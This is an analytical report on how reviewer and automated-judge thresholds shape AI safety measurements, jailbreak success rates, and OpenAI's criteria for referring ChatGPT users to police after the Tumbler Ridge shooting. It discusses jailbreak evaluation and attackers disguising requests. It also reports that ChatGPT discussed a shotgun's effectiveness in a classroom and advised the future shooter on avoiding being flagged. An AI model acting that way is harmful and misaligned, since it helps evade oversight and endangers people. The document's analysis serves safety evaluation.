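The reviewer who reports that 19% of outputs are harmful may be doing what a safety team wants, because that threshold is almost optimal if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The reported rate would be correct only at a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%, where the number of false alarms equals the number of misses and the reviewer overlooks nearly half of the harmful outputs. A team that uses the same yes-or-no decisions both to find harmful outputs and to estimate how common they are should therefore correct the estimate before publishing it.

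The correction is to solve the formula for a:

a = (reported rate − F)/(H − F)

Calculating the share of harmful outputs from reviewers' flags requires accurate error rates, especially when harm is rare. If a reviewer's false-alarm rate is 16% but researchers estimate it at 14%, they will calculate that 7.7% of outputs are harmful. If they estimate it at 18%, they will get 2.1%.

Comparisons between models are more reliable when the same reviewer judges both with the same error rates. The reported difference is then smaller than the true one, but the order is right. If one model produces harmful outputs 5% of the time and another 10%, the strict reviewer reports 2.8% and 4.6%, and the lenient one reports 19% and 23%. Comparing the strict reviewer's 4.6% for the worse model with the lenient reviewer's 19% for the better one would reverse the order.

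The same reviewer or automated judge may have different error rates for different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the judge's labels give success rates of 46% and 60%. These figures imply hit and false-alarm rates of 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge's sensitivity (d′) is similar on both, at 1.7 and 1.8, but its threshold (c) is 0.14 on the first and −0.38 on the second. The apparent difference in safety therefore comes almost entirely from the judge's threshold.

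In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the automated evaluator missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A model that was jailbroken equally often in both fields would therefore look safer in biology, unless false alarms offset the difference.

Repeated attempts can magnify false alarms. Many studies try each prompt several times and count it as broken if any attempt succeeds. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a reviewer who makes 50 attempts per prompt would report that 39% of prompts had broken a perfectly safe model. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 to each of 160 undisguised prompts and obtained a success rate of 83%. Judge error may explain little of that figure, since repeated sampling also gives the model more chances to produce something harmful. Many of the prompts were also innocuous, such as a request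 for tips on adult dating apps.

### Calibration, adjudication and automated judges

Before the main work begins, employers can hold calibration sessions where reviewers rate practice items and discuss their answers. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend at least one such session but warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. They describe researchers who focused on agreement when classifying television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Calibration can make reviewers' thresholds more alike without making them better, so employers should check d′ and c, as well as agreement, before and after the session.

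Training sessions also go out of date. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* argues that definitions change so often that retraining every group of annotators would cost too much, whereas a language model can read the latest version each time.

When reviewers still disagree, the rule for settling disputes acts as another threshold. The counts below come from applying three such rules to Kim and colleagues' ratings.

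| Rule | Harmful responses | Share of 525 |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must flag | 67 | 12.8% |
| A fifth reviewer decides disputes | 124 | 23.6% |
| One annotator's flag is enough | 210 | 40.0% |

Kim and colleagues used the second rule. The fifth reviewer, an experienced red teamer, judged 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful, so this reviewer's threshold alone could have moved the result anywhere between 12.8% and 40%. The three models ranked in the same order whether the disputed responses were decided or left out.

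Some instructions deliberately send doubtful items to adjudication. Annotators in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had to place borderline responses in a middle "suspicious" range, where disagreement could trigger another review. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the researchers hid the earlier labels and relabelled every item on which the automated evaluator and the human labels differed. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise measured agreement but never lower it, and it doesn't correct items that both the evaluator and the human labels got wrong.

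Automated judges trained or tuned on human labels tend to inherit the labellers' threshold. If the labellers counted vague answers as harmful, a judge that copies them perfectly will too. Some judges give a score, and the researcher picks the cut-off. Mu tested one called JADES, which counts a response as at least partly successful at a score of 0.25 or higher and as fully successful at 0.75 or higher. With the lower cut-off, the success rate includes partial help.

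Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on 330 responses, none of which was an outright refusal. People had labelled 73 of the responses as successful jailbreaks. JADES agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of the responses, and the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed on 85.5%. The published rates imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 that people had labelled as successful. It would therefore report a success rate of 26%, fairly close to the human figure of 22%, even though more than a third of the responses it flagged were false positives.

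Using several automated judges doesn't remove the need to check thresholds. Pairs of judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, though overall trends were generally similar. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models rated the harmfulness of stereotypes more consistently than people did, but they avoided the top of the scale. Averaging their ratings would reduce the effect of differences between models but not of this shared tendency. Automated judges may also have less guidance than human annotators, since the annotators in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) had training and a detailed rubric that the language models lacked.

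### Error or a difference in values

Hit and false-alarm rates depend on a reference standard, and researchers disagree about whether a single right answer exists. Some treat disagreement between raters as error and resolve it by majority vote, discussion or a tie-breaker, while others treat it as information about people's differing values. Aroyo and colleagues lean towards the second view and avoid assuming that differences between raters are biases to remove.

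In the DICES figures, whether a threshold looks too high or too low depends on whose labels are the reference. Suppose the expert called half of the conversations unsafe. Measured against the expert's labels, the crowd's majority catches 40% of unsafe conversations and has a false-alarm rate of 8%, for a c of 0.83, which makes the crowd look far too reluctant to flag. Measured against the crowd's labels, the expert catches 83% and has a false-alarm rate of 39%, for a c of −0.35, which makes the expert look too eager. The d′ is about 1.2 either way, so the ratings cannot show whose threshold is wrong.

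If disagreement between reviewers is error, a reviewer's threshold is wrong when it differs from the optimal one, given the correct labels and the agreed weights for missed harms and false alarms. Averaging ratings can remove random mistakes but not a bias that most reviewers share. If most of a team sets the threshold for flagging too high, a majority vote will flag too little, and a colleague with a sensible threshold will appear to flag too much.

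If disagreement reflects values, a reviewer who flags more than others may worry more about missing harmful outputs, or may consider harmful what others consider merely rude. An employer can still say that the reviewer's threshold doesn't suit company policy, and a researcher can test whether the reviewer applies it consistently. But neither can conclude from the disagreement that the reviewer is wrong about what is harmful.

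Kim and colleagues found that each annotator gave the highest grades to categories related to their own disability. Personal experience may have helped them notice harm that others missed (higher sensitivity) or made them care more about missing it (a higher cost ratio). The grades fit both explanations, but asking annotators to explain their grades and seeing whether this changes their colleagues' minds might help distinguish the two.

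Kraus and Kroll propose a compromise that depends on the task. Counting words has one right answer, so disagreement is error. Identifying what a picture shows can be well defined but still leave some room for reasonable disagreement. Identifying sexist language depends on people's own beliefs, so researchers should preserve the differences. They reject keeping every rating, however, because subjective tasks also contain careless mistakes. Having the same people rate some items again after a few weeks would help identify these mistakes, because a careless rater will often change their answer, while someone with a settled view usually will not.

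Red-team work combines several of these tasks. A chemist can determine whether instructions for a bomb would work, so a reviewer who gets that factual question wrong has made an error. There is no comparable test for whether a response to a disabled user is pitying. For outputs like that, researchers could publish the share of raters who saw harm, so that readers can apply their own threshold.

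## OpenAI's threshold for reporting ChatGPT users to police

Safety staff at AI companies sometimes have to decide whether to tell the police about a user. The best-documented case is OpenAI's review of a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The review in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. The US magazine Mother Jones reported that the user had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to law enforcement (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

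Mother Jones reports that a group of staff debated whether to notify police, and that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for doing so. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If that is true, the evidence met the reviewers' threshold, and company leaders applied a higher one. The court has not yet ruled on the claim.

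On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school, before killing herself. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Infobae reports that OpenAI said in court that she averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These figures cover a period extending well after the ban, so they must at least partly describe the second account.

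Banning a user without reporting them can also leave reviewers with less evidence. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed the second account, so reviewers could not weigh later messages together with those from June. Reviewers might have gathered more evidence by leaving the first account open and watching it, but OpenAI would then have knowingly served a user it considered dangerous.

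### Why the two decisions have different thresholds

Reviewers decide on a ban mainly by judging from the text whether a conversation broke the rules, but to decide on a police report they must predict whether the user is likely to hurt someone. Suppose they are 95% sure that a conversation broke the rules and think there is a 0.5% chance that the user will attack someone. The decision to ban the user is easy. If reviewers compare the expected harms, reporting the user is worthwhile only if failing to report a real attacker is at least 199 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. If police could stop only one in five of the attackers they heard about, an attack would have to be at least about 1,000 times as bad as a needless report.

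A mistaken report to police can also do more harm than a mistaken ban. A wrongly banned user loses an account and can appeal, but police may visit a wrongly reported user, and OpenAI cannot undo that. Banning the account without reporting it was therefore consistent, though the threshold for reporting may still be a poor one.

OpenAI has since announced milder steps. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat by mistake does the user little harm, so it can be justified by much weaker evidence than a report to police.

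In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also banned users who asked about poisons and biological weapons, but had not told the authorities about them. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds of people had asked since the summer of 2025. Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the Journal most of the questions were about poisons. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian summary of the Journal's report, describes a user who asked how to prepare ricin, a deadly poison, and then reportedly referred to killing his parents. The Journal could not establish whether the users were seriously seeking weapons or testing the chatbot.

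These cases show that a standard based on "credible" and "imminent" planning covers how likely an attack is and how soon it might happen, but not how many people it could kill. If a biological attack would be 1,000 times as bad as a shooting, a reviewer who weighs the possible harms should report it at roughly a thousandth of the probability. A user might therefore be worth reporting even if their chance of succeeding is too low to seem credible. But many students and novelists ask about poisons, and a threshold that low could send police to a lot of them.

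Requiring imminence can also rule out reporting attacks that are months away. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the review, so even a reviewer who was certain that it would happen might not have called it imminent. In other cases, evidence of imminence comes too late for human review to help. Mother Jones describes chat logs in which the alleged gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun three minutes before he began firing. He had previously asked when the student union would be busiest and what happens to school shooters in court, but he gave no date in those questions.

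### How OpenAI changed its criteria

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may" refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to police. It did not refer people at risk of harming only themselves, citing users' privacy. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* also reported this policy in September 2025.

O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 describes looser criteria for reporting users to police over violence. OpenAI had made the criteria "more flexible" because a user planning an attack may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if OpenAI discovered it today.

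OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the whole process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. Staff then investigate a smaller group of cases in depth, using structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it repeats that users need not have spelled out a target, means and timing.

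The words "imminent" and "credible" remain in the criteria, but reviewers can use more kinds of evidence to judge whether a case meets them. This could lower the threshold, but it could also raise sensitivity. A reviewer who can consider everything in a long conversation, rather than only explicit plans, might find more real plans without reporting more harmless people. OpenAI's descriptions are consistent with either effect.

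The timing of the change is also unclear. O'Leary wrote in the letter that it happened "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked for a date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. That would be before the attack, but OpenAI told police about the account only afterwards, so it apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already closed.

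OpenAI's statement that it would report the account today is also not a fair test of the new criteria, because the people who made that judgment knew what the user had done. A better test would mix the June 2025 file, with identifying details changed, with files on banned users who harmed nobody. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would then apply the new criteria to all of them. The results would show how many harmless users OpenAI would have to report to catch a case like this one.

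### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It also did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

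OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, along with the number of government requests for user data. It does not list referrals over violence, so there is nothing to compare the October figure with.

Even a full series of such counts would not show whether the threshold had moved. In an invented example, 40 users a quarter are planning an attack. Automated systems send 20 of them to human reviewers, along with 19,980 harmless users. The reviewers have a d′ of 2 and refer 0.5% of the harmless users. The table shows how three separate changes would affect the count.

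| Change | Referrals | Planned attacks referred, out of 40 | Harmless users referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 6 | 100 |
| Reviewers lower their threshold | 207 | 7 | 200 |
| Automated systems send twice as many users of both kinds | 211 | 11 | 200 |
| Reviewers' d′ rises to 3 | 113 | 13 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold and widening automated detection each roughly double the number of referrals to police, but wider detection finds more of the real plans for violence. Improving reviewers' judgment finds the most real plans and barely changes the number of referrals. A rise in referrals is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI is preventing more violence.

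Several of these things may have changed in 2026. Besides the new criteria, O'Leary promised periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated detection systems. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to help the chatbot detect risks that emerge gradually. If ChatGPT now redirects or ends worrying conversations, reviewers may have less text to judge.

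OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. According to Rijo, one concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If the 54 days were continuous, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter.

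His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The case cannot yet be counted as a hit or a false alarm. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the referral led to an innocent man spending nearly two months in custody.

### The case against reporting more users

Soon after the attack, Geist argued in his column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that making companies report what users privately type would weaken privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. He warned that if the standard is too low, users could face police investigations "or worse". He also thought it would be hard to limit such a duty to chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and documents stored online.

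Counting the harm from each false alarm captures only part of these harms, because surveillance affects every user whose conversations a company scans, including those it never reports. If people stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot because they fear the police, some may lose a chance to calm down, and reviewers will see less evidence about those who are dangerous.

Reports also take up police time. If reviewers in the invented example lowered their threshold until they referred 5% of harmless users instead of 0.5%, they would refer 13 of the planned attacks instead of 6, but about 1,000 harmless people instead of 100. There would be around 125 more needless reports for each extra plan referred, and about 1 in 80 reports would concern a real plan, compared with 1 in 19 before. Officers who kept finding nothing might start to demand more evidence before acting, as people in the prevalence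 experiments did when targets were rare and they received feedback. The harm from each false alarm would then grow with the number of reports, because each false alarm would make officers less likely to act on the next report.

OpenAI makes just over two referrals a day worldwide, which seems unlikely to overwhelm police forces. The objection that police would be overwhelmed would be much stronger against a legal duty that covered every chatbot, email and storage service.

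OpenAI also has a reason to share some information on weaker evidence. Mother Jones reports that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people will carry out an attack, that a worrying conversation makes it 50 times as likely, and that a worrying police record makes it 20 times as likely. The conversation alone raises the chance to about 1 in 2,000, and the police record alone raises it to about 1 in 5,000. Together, if they are independent, they raise it to about 1 in 100. Neither OpenAI nor the police could have reached that estimate without the other's information.

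The best threshold therefore depends on what police do with a report. Checking a name against records intrudes on a harmless user much less than sending armed officers does, so it can be justified at a lower probability that the user is dangerous. Even if police only checked records, they would still have the user's private conversations.

Geist concedes that reporting the account would have been better in hindsight, but he thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether staff followed it. That is fair to the individual reviewers but less convincing for the company, which wrote the criteria, because staff can faithfully follow a process whose threshold is far too high. Geist wants companies to publish their standards so that governments can set uniform ones if they find the companies' standards too strict.

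### Why misses are easier to see than false alarms

If OpenAI fails to report a user who then kills people, the failure may become news worldwide, but if it reports a harmless user, perhaps only that user, a few officers and OpenAI find out. Successful reports are also hard to recognise, because nobody can be sure that an attack would have happened if police had not stepped in.

A single public miss is therefore very weak evidence about the threshold. Suppose reviewers assess ten future attackers, and that a good threshold has a 30% chance of missing each one while a bad threshold has a 70% chance. The chance of at least one miss is 97% with the good threshold and almost 100% with the bad one, so the public would probably hear about a terrible mistake in either case. As in the earlier worked examples, even an optimal reviewer misses many harmful cases when harm is rare.

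The staff's advice in June 2025 would be better evidence, because they gave it before anyone knew the outcome. If two reviewers did recommend calling the police, at least some people saw the danger at the time. But their recommendation would not show much insight if they often recommended reporting users who never hurt anyone, for example because they wanted to report a tenth of all the accounts they read.

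A safety team that lowers its reporting threshold after every publicised attack, and never hears about the harmless people it reports, will tend to set the threshold too low. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly apologised for not alerting police, as Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* notes, but there is no comparable public pressure on behalf of people whom OpenAI reported needlessly. Before a first attack, the pressure may instead be to set the threshold too high, since banned users can appeal but nobody complains about a plan that has not been carried out.

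### Lawsuits and legislation

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the attack from victims' families, survivors, the British Columbia government and the local school district. Infobae reports that the defendants have asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that they had no duty to warn police and that the US Constitution's free speech guarantee protects conversations with chatbots.

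British Columbia also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. A judge who ordered such changes would be setting part of the threshold for reporting users to police. Unless OpenAI disclosed its other decisions, the judge would have only one well-known failure to report to base the decision on.

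The lawsuits could reveal what reviewers knew in June 2025. OpenAI wants to keep the full chat history sealed, arguing that disclosure could affect the police investigation. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) describes Mother Jones reports on some of the conversations, in which ChatGPT discussed the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid being flagged. Readers can't judge the review fairly without knowing which messages came before the June ban and which of those the reviewers saw.

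In February, Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report worrying behaviour to police. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called for a national minimum threshold for reporting, and Global News reported that the federal government was preparing several AI safety bills. In November, the province's outgoing attorney general was still calling for changes to the Criminal Code. In the United States, companies have no general duty to report users who ask about biological weapons or poisons, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Where a legal duty exists, a company has less freedom to weigh the benefits and harms of reporting for itself.

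### Figures that would allow a judgment

| Figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Accounts that staff reviewed, banned, escalated and referred each quarter, with the dates of any changes to criteria or detection | Whether reviewers refer a larger share of cases or just see more of them |
| What police found after each referral, including cases where they found no danger | How many referrals were false alarms |
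| Known attackers who had used ChatGPT, and the stage at which OpenAI passed over each one | How many misses came from automated detection and how many from human review |
| Results when reviewers who do not know the outcomes judge old files under both sets of criteria | How far the new criteria changed decisions on the same evidence |
| How many needless referrals OpenAI would accept in order to report one real plan | The cost ratio against which to judge the threshold |

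Some of these would be hard to collect. Police may not tell OpenAI what they found, and an investigation that finds nothing does not prove that a user was harmless. Following up on users whom OpenAI decided not to report would require the intrusion that the threshold is meant to prevent. There are also few attackers, so several years of data might still leave the miss rate very uncertain.

Child sexual abuse images are easier to assess, because people can check each image's contents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the old one in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones. If both classifiers were tested on the same images, the new one produced fewer false positives.

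OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, so it will not show how many users OpenAI reported under the criteria it applied in June 2025. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of account bans.

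## Limits of the expected-value standard

If a company published how many needless police referrals it would accept to catch one real plan, it would be stating how much worse it considers a missed plan than a needless referral. Critics could object that no one could honestly give such a number, or that one number cannot cover every kind of harm. They could also object that people do not value outcomes as the expected-value formula assumes, or that the formula fails when one decision affects the next.

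### Whose costs count

The expected-value formula requires a miss and a false alarm to be valued on the same scale. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans to act as moderators. Each respondent judged 16 invented cases, four each on election denial, claims against vaccines, Holocaust denial and climate change denial. The cases varied in who posted the misinformation, how many followers they had, whether they had posted misinformation before and what the consequences were. Respondents decided whether to remove the posts and whether to warn or suspend the account.

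Respondents removed the posts in 58% of the climate cases and 71% of the Holocaust cases, with the other two topics in between. They suspended accounts less often, in 35% to 51% of cases. Changing the consequences from none to severe, such as a violent demonstration in which five people died, raised the chance of removal by 9 percentage points and the chance of suspension by 19. A repeated offence raised the chance of removal by 4 points and the chance of suspension by 17.

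Most Democrats removed the posts on every topic. Republicans split almost evenly on three of the topics and mostly left up the posts denying climate change. The gap remained among respondents whose beliefs were accurate, so Republicans' greater tendency to believe the false claims doesn't fully explain it. The parties seem to differ partly in how they weigh free speech against harm. When asked to choose, 64% of Republicans put freedom of expression ahead of stopping disinformation, and 66% of Democrats did the reverse.

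These answers do not give a cost ratio, because respondents knew that the posts were false or misleading and what had followed from them, so nobody had to act on uncertain evidence. But some answers suggest that a ratio may not exist for everyone. A respondent who would leave a post up even when certain that it was false and had led to deaths values catching it no more than missing it, so no amount of evidence would justify removal for them. This person rejects the policy, and changing k would not bring them closer to a colleague who accepts it.

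Kozyreva and colleagues call the values at stake "incommensurate", meaning that they have no common measure. *Attitudes toward free speech, content moderation, and punishment of misinformation spreaders during infectious disease outbreaks* similarly found that attitudes to free speech, moderation and punishment were separate, and the questionnaire's designers decided against combining them into one score. Still, people trade off separate values every day, and a moderator has to do so whenever a doubtful post arrives.

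Companies can put a price on errors if they count only their own losses. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built mostly by researchers at the US company Zefr, that decides when to trust a language model's moderation verdict and when to pay a person to check it. The team priced a check at the reviewer's hourly rate, and an undetected error at the future income the company would lose from customers who left because of such errors. On these figures, a human check cost about 0.64 times as much as an error.

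The survey respondents were thinking about deaths and free speech, whereas this price measures only an error's effect on one company's income. A trivial error that annoyed a large customer could cost a great deal more than one that hurt a stranger but lost no customers, which would cost nothing. The price is also the same for a wrongful removal and a missed violation, though hardly any respondents would accept that the two are equally bad.

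Defenders of the standard can reply that k need not be exact. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) showed that expected value changes very little near its maximum, so even a fairly large shift in the threshold loses little. In the earlier queue of 10,000 items, of which 200 are harmful, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 might use the best threshold for a k of 20. If the true k is 10 or 40, the total cost is only about 9% above the minimum, but if it is 4 or 100, the total cost is 50% to 60% above. People who agree on k to within a factor of two therefore don't need to settle the difference, but the reply does not help those who are further apart.

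### When some harms are much worse than others

Suppose a reviewer reads two outputs. The first has a 2% chance of being usable instructions for a biological weapon, and missing such instructions would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The second has a 15% chance of being harassment, and missing harassment would be 5 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Chance of harm | k | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of flagging | Best decision |
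|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible weapon instructions | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 0.98 | Flag |
| Possible harassment | 15% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Pass |

No single probability threshold gets both cases right, because any threshold low enough to flag the first also flags the second. A reviewer who flagged everything above 10% would miss the first and wrongly flag the second.

The expected-value rule still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't require k to be constant. The reviewer should use a separate threshold of 1/(1 + k) for each kind of harm. This requires judging both how likely the output is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. An employer could help by publishing a value of k for each category.

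Setting a separate threshold for each subject can be worthwhile. Suppose half of the 10,000 items concern a subject where k is 5 and half concern one where k is 35, and reviewers can tell the subjects apart. A single threshold set for the average k of 20 results in a loss of 1,885 units, while separate thresholds result in a loss of about 1,660, or 12% less.

Separate thresholds make reviewers harder to measure, however. An analyst who pooled this reviewer's decisions across both subjects would find a d′ of 1.8 instead of 2, and an implied k of 17. The analyst would slightly underestimate how perceptive the reviewer is and would not see that the reviewer was applying two quite different ratios. Decision records therefore need to include the type of harm as well as the verdict.

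The survey gives some evidence that people adjust for severity, though respondents knew the consequences, which a reviewer has to predict. Severity mattered about twice as much for suspending an account as for removing a post. That fits the legal principle of proportionality, which Kozyreva and colleagues describe as reserving harsh measures for cases where milder ones would not be enough. A reviewer may need different thresholds for a warning label and a ban, just as a ban and a report to police need different ones.

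### Distorted values and probabilities

The formula also assumes that a loss twice as large counts twice as much. But according to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people feel each extra unit of loss less than the one before. They also weigh losses more heavily than gains and overweight small probabilities.

Kaivanto (2014), in *The Effect of Decentralized Behavioral Decision Making on System-Level Risk*, calculated where such a person would set the threshold. His example is an employee who has to spot phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. Falling for a phishing email carries a loss of 20 units, correctly reporting one 0.5, reporting a genuine email 0.25 and opening a genuine email zero. The employee expects 1 email in 50 to be malicious.

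A miss is therefore 19.5 units worse than a hit, and a false alarm is 0.25 units worse than a correct rejection, so k is 78. Kaivanto then applied three distortions.

- To reflect the fading impact of larger losses, he raised each cost to the power 0.88. The employee now acts as if k were only about 45, and the optimal β rises from 0.63 to 1.08.
- Loss aversion multiplies every loss by 2.25. Since all four outcomes here are costs or zero, the multiplier appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels out.
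- Distorted probabilities make the problem much harder to solve. With the usual curved weights, there may be more than one best cut. Kaivanto replaced the curve with a straight line, w(p) = ap + b, that jumps at 0 and 1. The constants then cancel too, leaving the ordinary odds of (1 − p)/p.

The first distortion remains, and it makes the employee demand more evidence before reporting an email. The effect is small when malicious emails are easy to recognise, with misses rising from about 5% to 7% at a d′ of 3. But Kaivanto argues that skilled attackers lower their victims' d′, for example by pretending to be someone the victim knows. At a d′ of 0.5, if the employee knows how poor the evidence is, misses rise from 12% to 46% and false alarms fall from 75% to 34%. Kaivanto concludes that an organisation that assumes undistorted decisions will underestimate its risk. His evidence comes from a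 model and simulations, so the conclusion still needs testing on real employees.

Much earlier, Galanter and Holman (1967), in *Some invariances of the isosensitivity function and their implications for the utility function of money*, had tried to infer how people value money from their detection decisions in a hearing task. Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, plots their results. Different payoffs produced different hit and false-alarm rates, all of which lay along one curve, as they should if payoffs move the criterion without changing sensitivity.

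Galanter (1974) interprets these experiments as support for a power law, in which the value of a sum of money is the sum raised to a fixed power. Under such a law, multiplying every payoff by ten does not change the best criterion. He had earlier asked people directly how happy various gains would make them, and found a power of about 0.43. Kornbrot, Donnelly and Galanter (1981) later returned to estimating such values from detection data in *Estimates of utility function parameters from signal-detection experiments*.

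A power of 0.43 turns rewards of 3 and 1 into subjective values of 1.6 and 1. This is close to the result of the earlier experiment with dots, where people acted as if the answer with the higher reward were worth about one and a half times as much as the other. But those participants were earning points, and the researchers attributed their behaviour to a wish to be right, an explanation that fits a measured criterion just as well.

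The difficulty is general. *Towards the Design of Prospect-Theory based Human Decision Rules for Hypothesis Testing* (2016) models a decision-maker with two functions, one that distorts probabilities and one that distorts costs. An observer sees only their combined effect on the cutoff, so the two are as hard to separate as k and a reviewer's belief about prevalence were in the signal-strength test. Separating them would take further evidence, such as the choices between gambles that Ackermann and Landy collected, and even those choices did not predict people's criteria closely.

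None of this shows that the reviewer *should* use distorted values. If a successful attack does 78 times as much damage as a needless report, an employee who feels that it does only 45 times as much is making a mistake, and the employer can correct it with a clear instruction. The objection has more force when the curve describes a judgment people would defend on reflection, such as that a harm to one person matters more than the same total harm spread thinly over thousands. In that case, the damage figures used in the formula were wrong, and k should change.

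### Decisions that affect one another

The formula considers each item separately, but a review team has limited hours. In the shared example, the best threshold for a k of 20 is a 4.8% chance of harm, which flags about 865 of the 10,000 items. If investigators can follow up only 400, the team should raise the threshold to 11% so that it flags only 400. It then catches 109 harmful items instead of 142. Someone who inferred the team's values from these decisions would get a k of about 8, although the team's k is still 20 and it raised the threshold only because it had too few investigators.

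A fixed threshold also stops making sense, because the right decision about one item now depends on what else arrived that day. The team would do better to rank the items and work down the list. It need not rank them by probability of harm. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI answers by multiplying the chance of error by how easily a reviewer could fix the error and by how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of the review.

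Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 20% of the answers. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value sent almost the same number of wrong answers to review. But after repairs, 88% of the wrong answers were still uncorrected under the first ranking and 72% under the second. The second ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because they were harder to fix. The test used planted errors and automatic repairs, with no human reviewers. Park and colleagues add that their score measures expected value only if the risks are accurate, the severity numbers are real quantities and losses can be added together. They do not claim to have established that these conditions hold in any working system.

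People who want harmful outputs also react to being stopped. Kaivanto cites an experiment in which people were 4.5 times as likely to click the link in a malicious email when it appeared to come from someone they recognised. If attackers disguised their requests well enough to lower the reviewer's d′ from 2 to 1, the cost in the shared example would rise from 1,885 to about 3,415 units. Moving to the new best threshold would reduce that cost by only about 2 units. In this case almost all of the increase comes from lost sensitivity, so adjusting the threshold is the wrong remedy.

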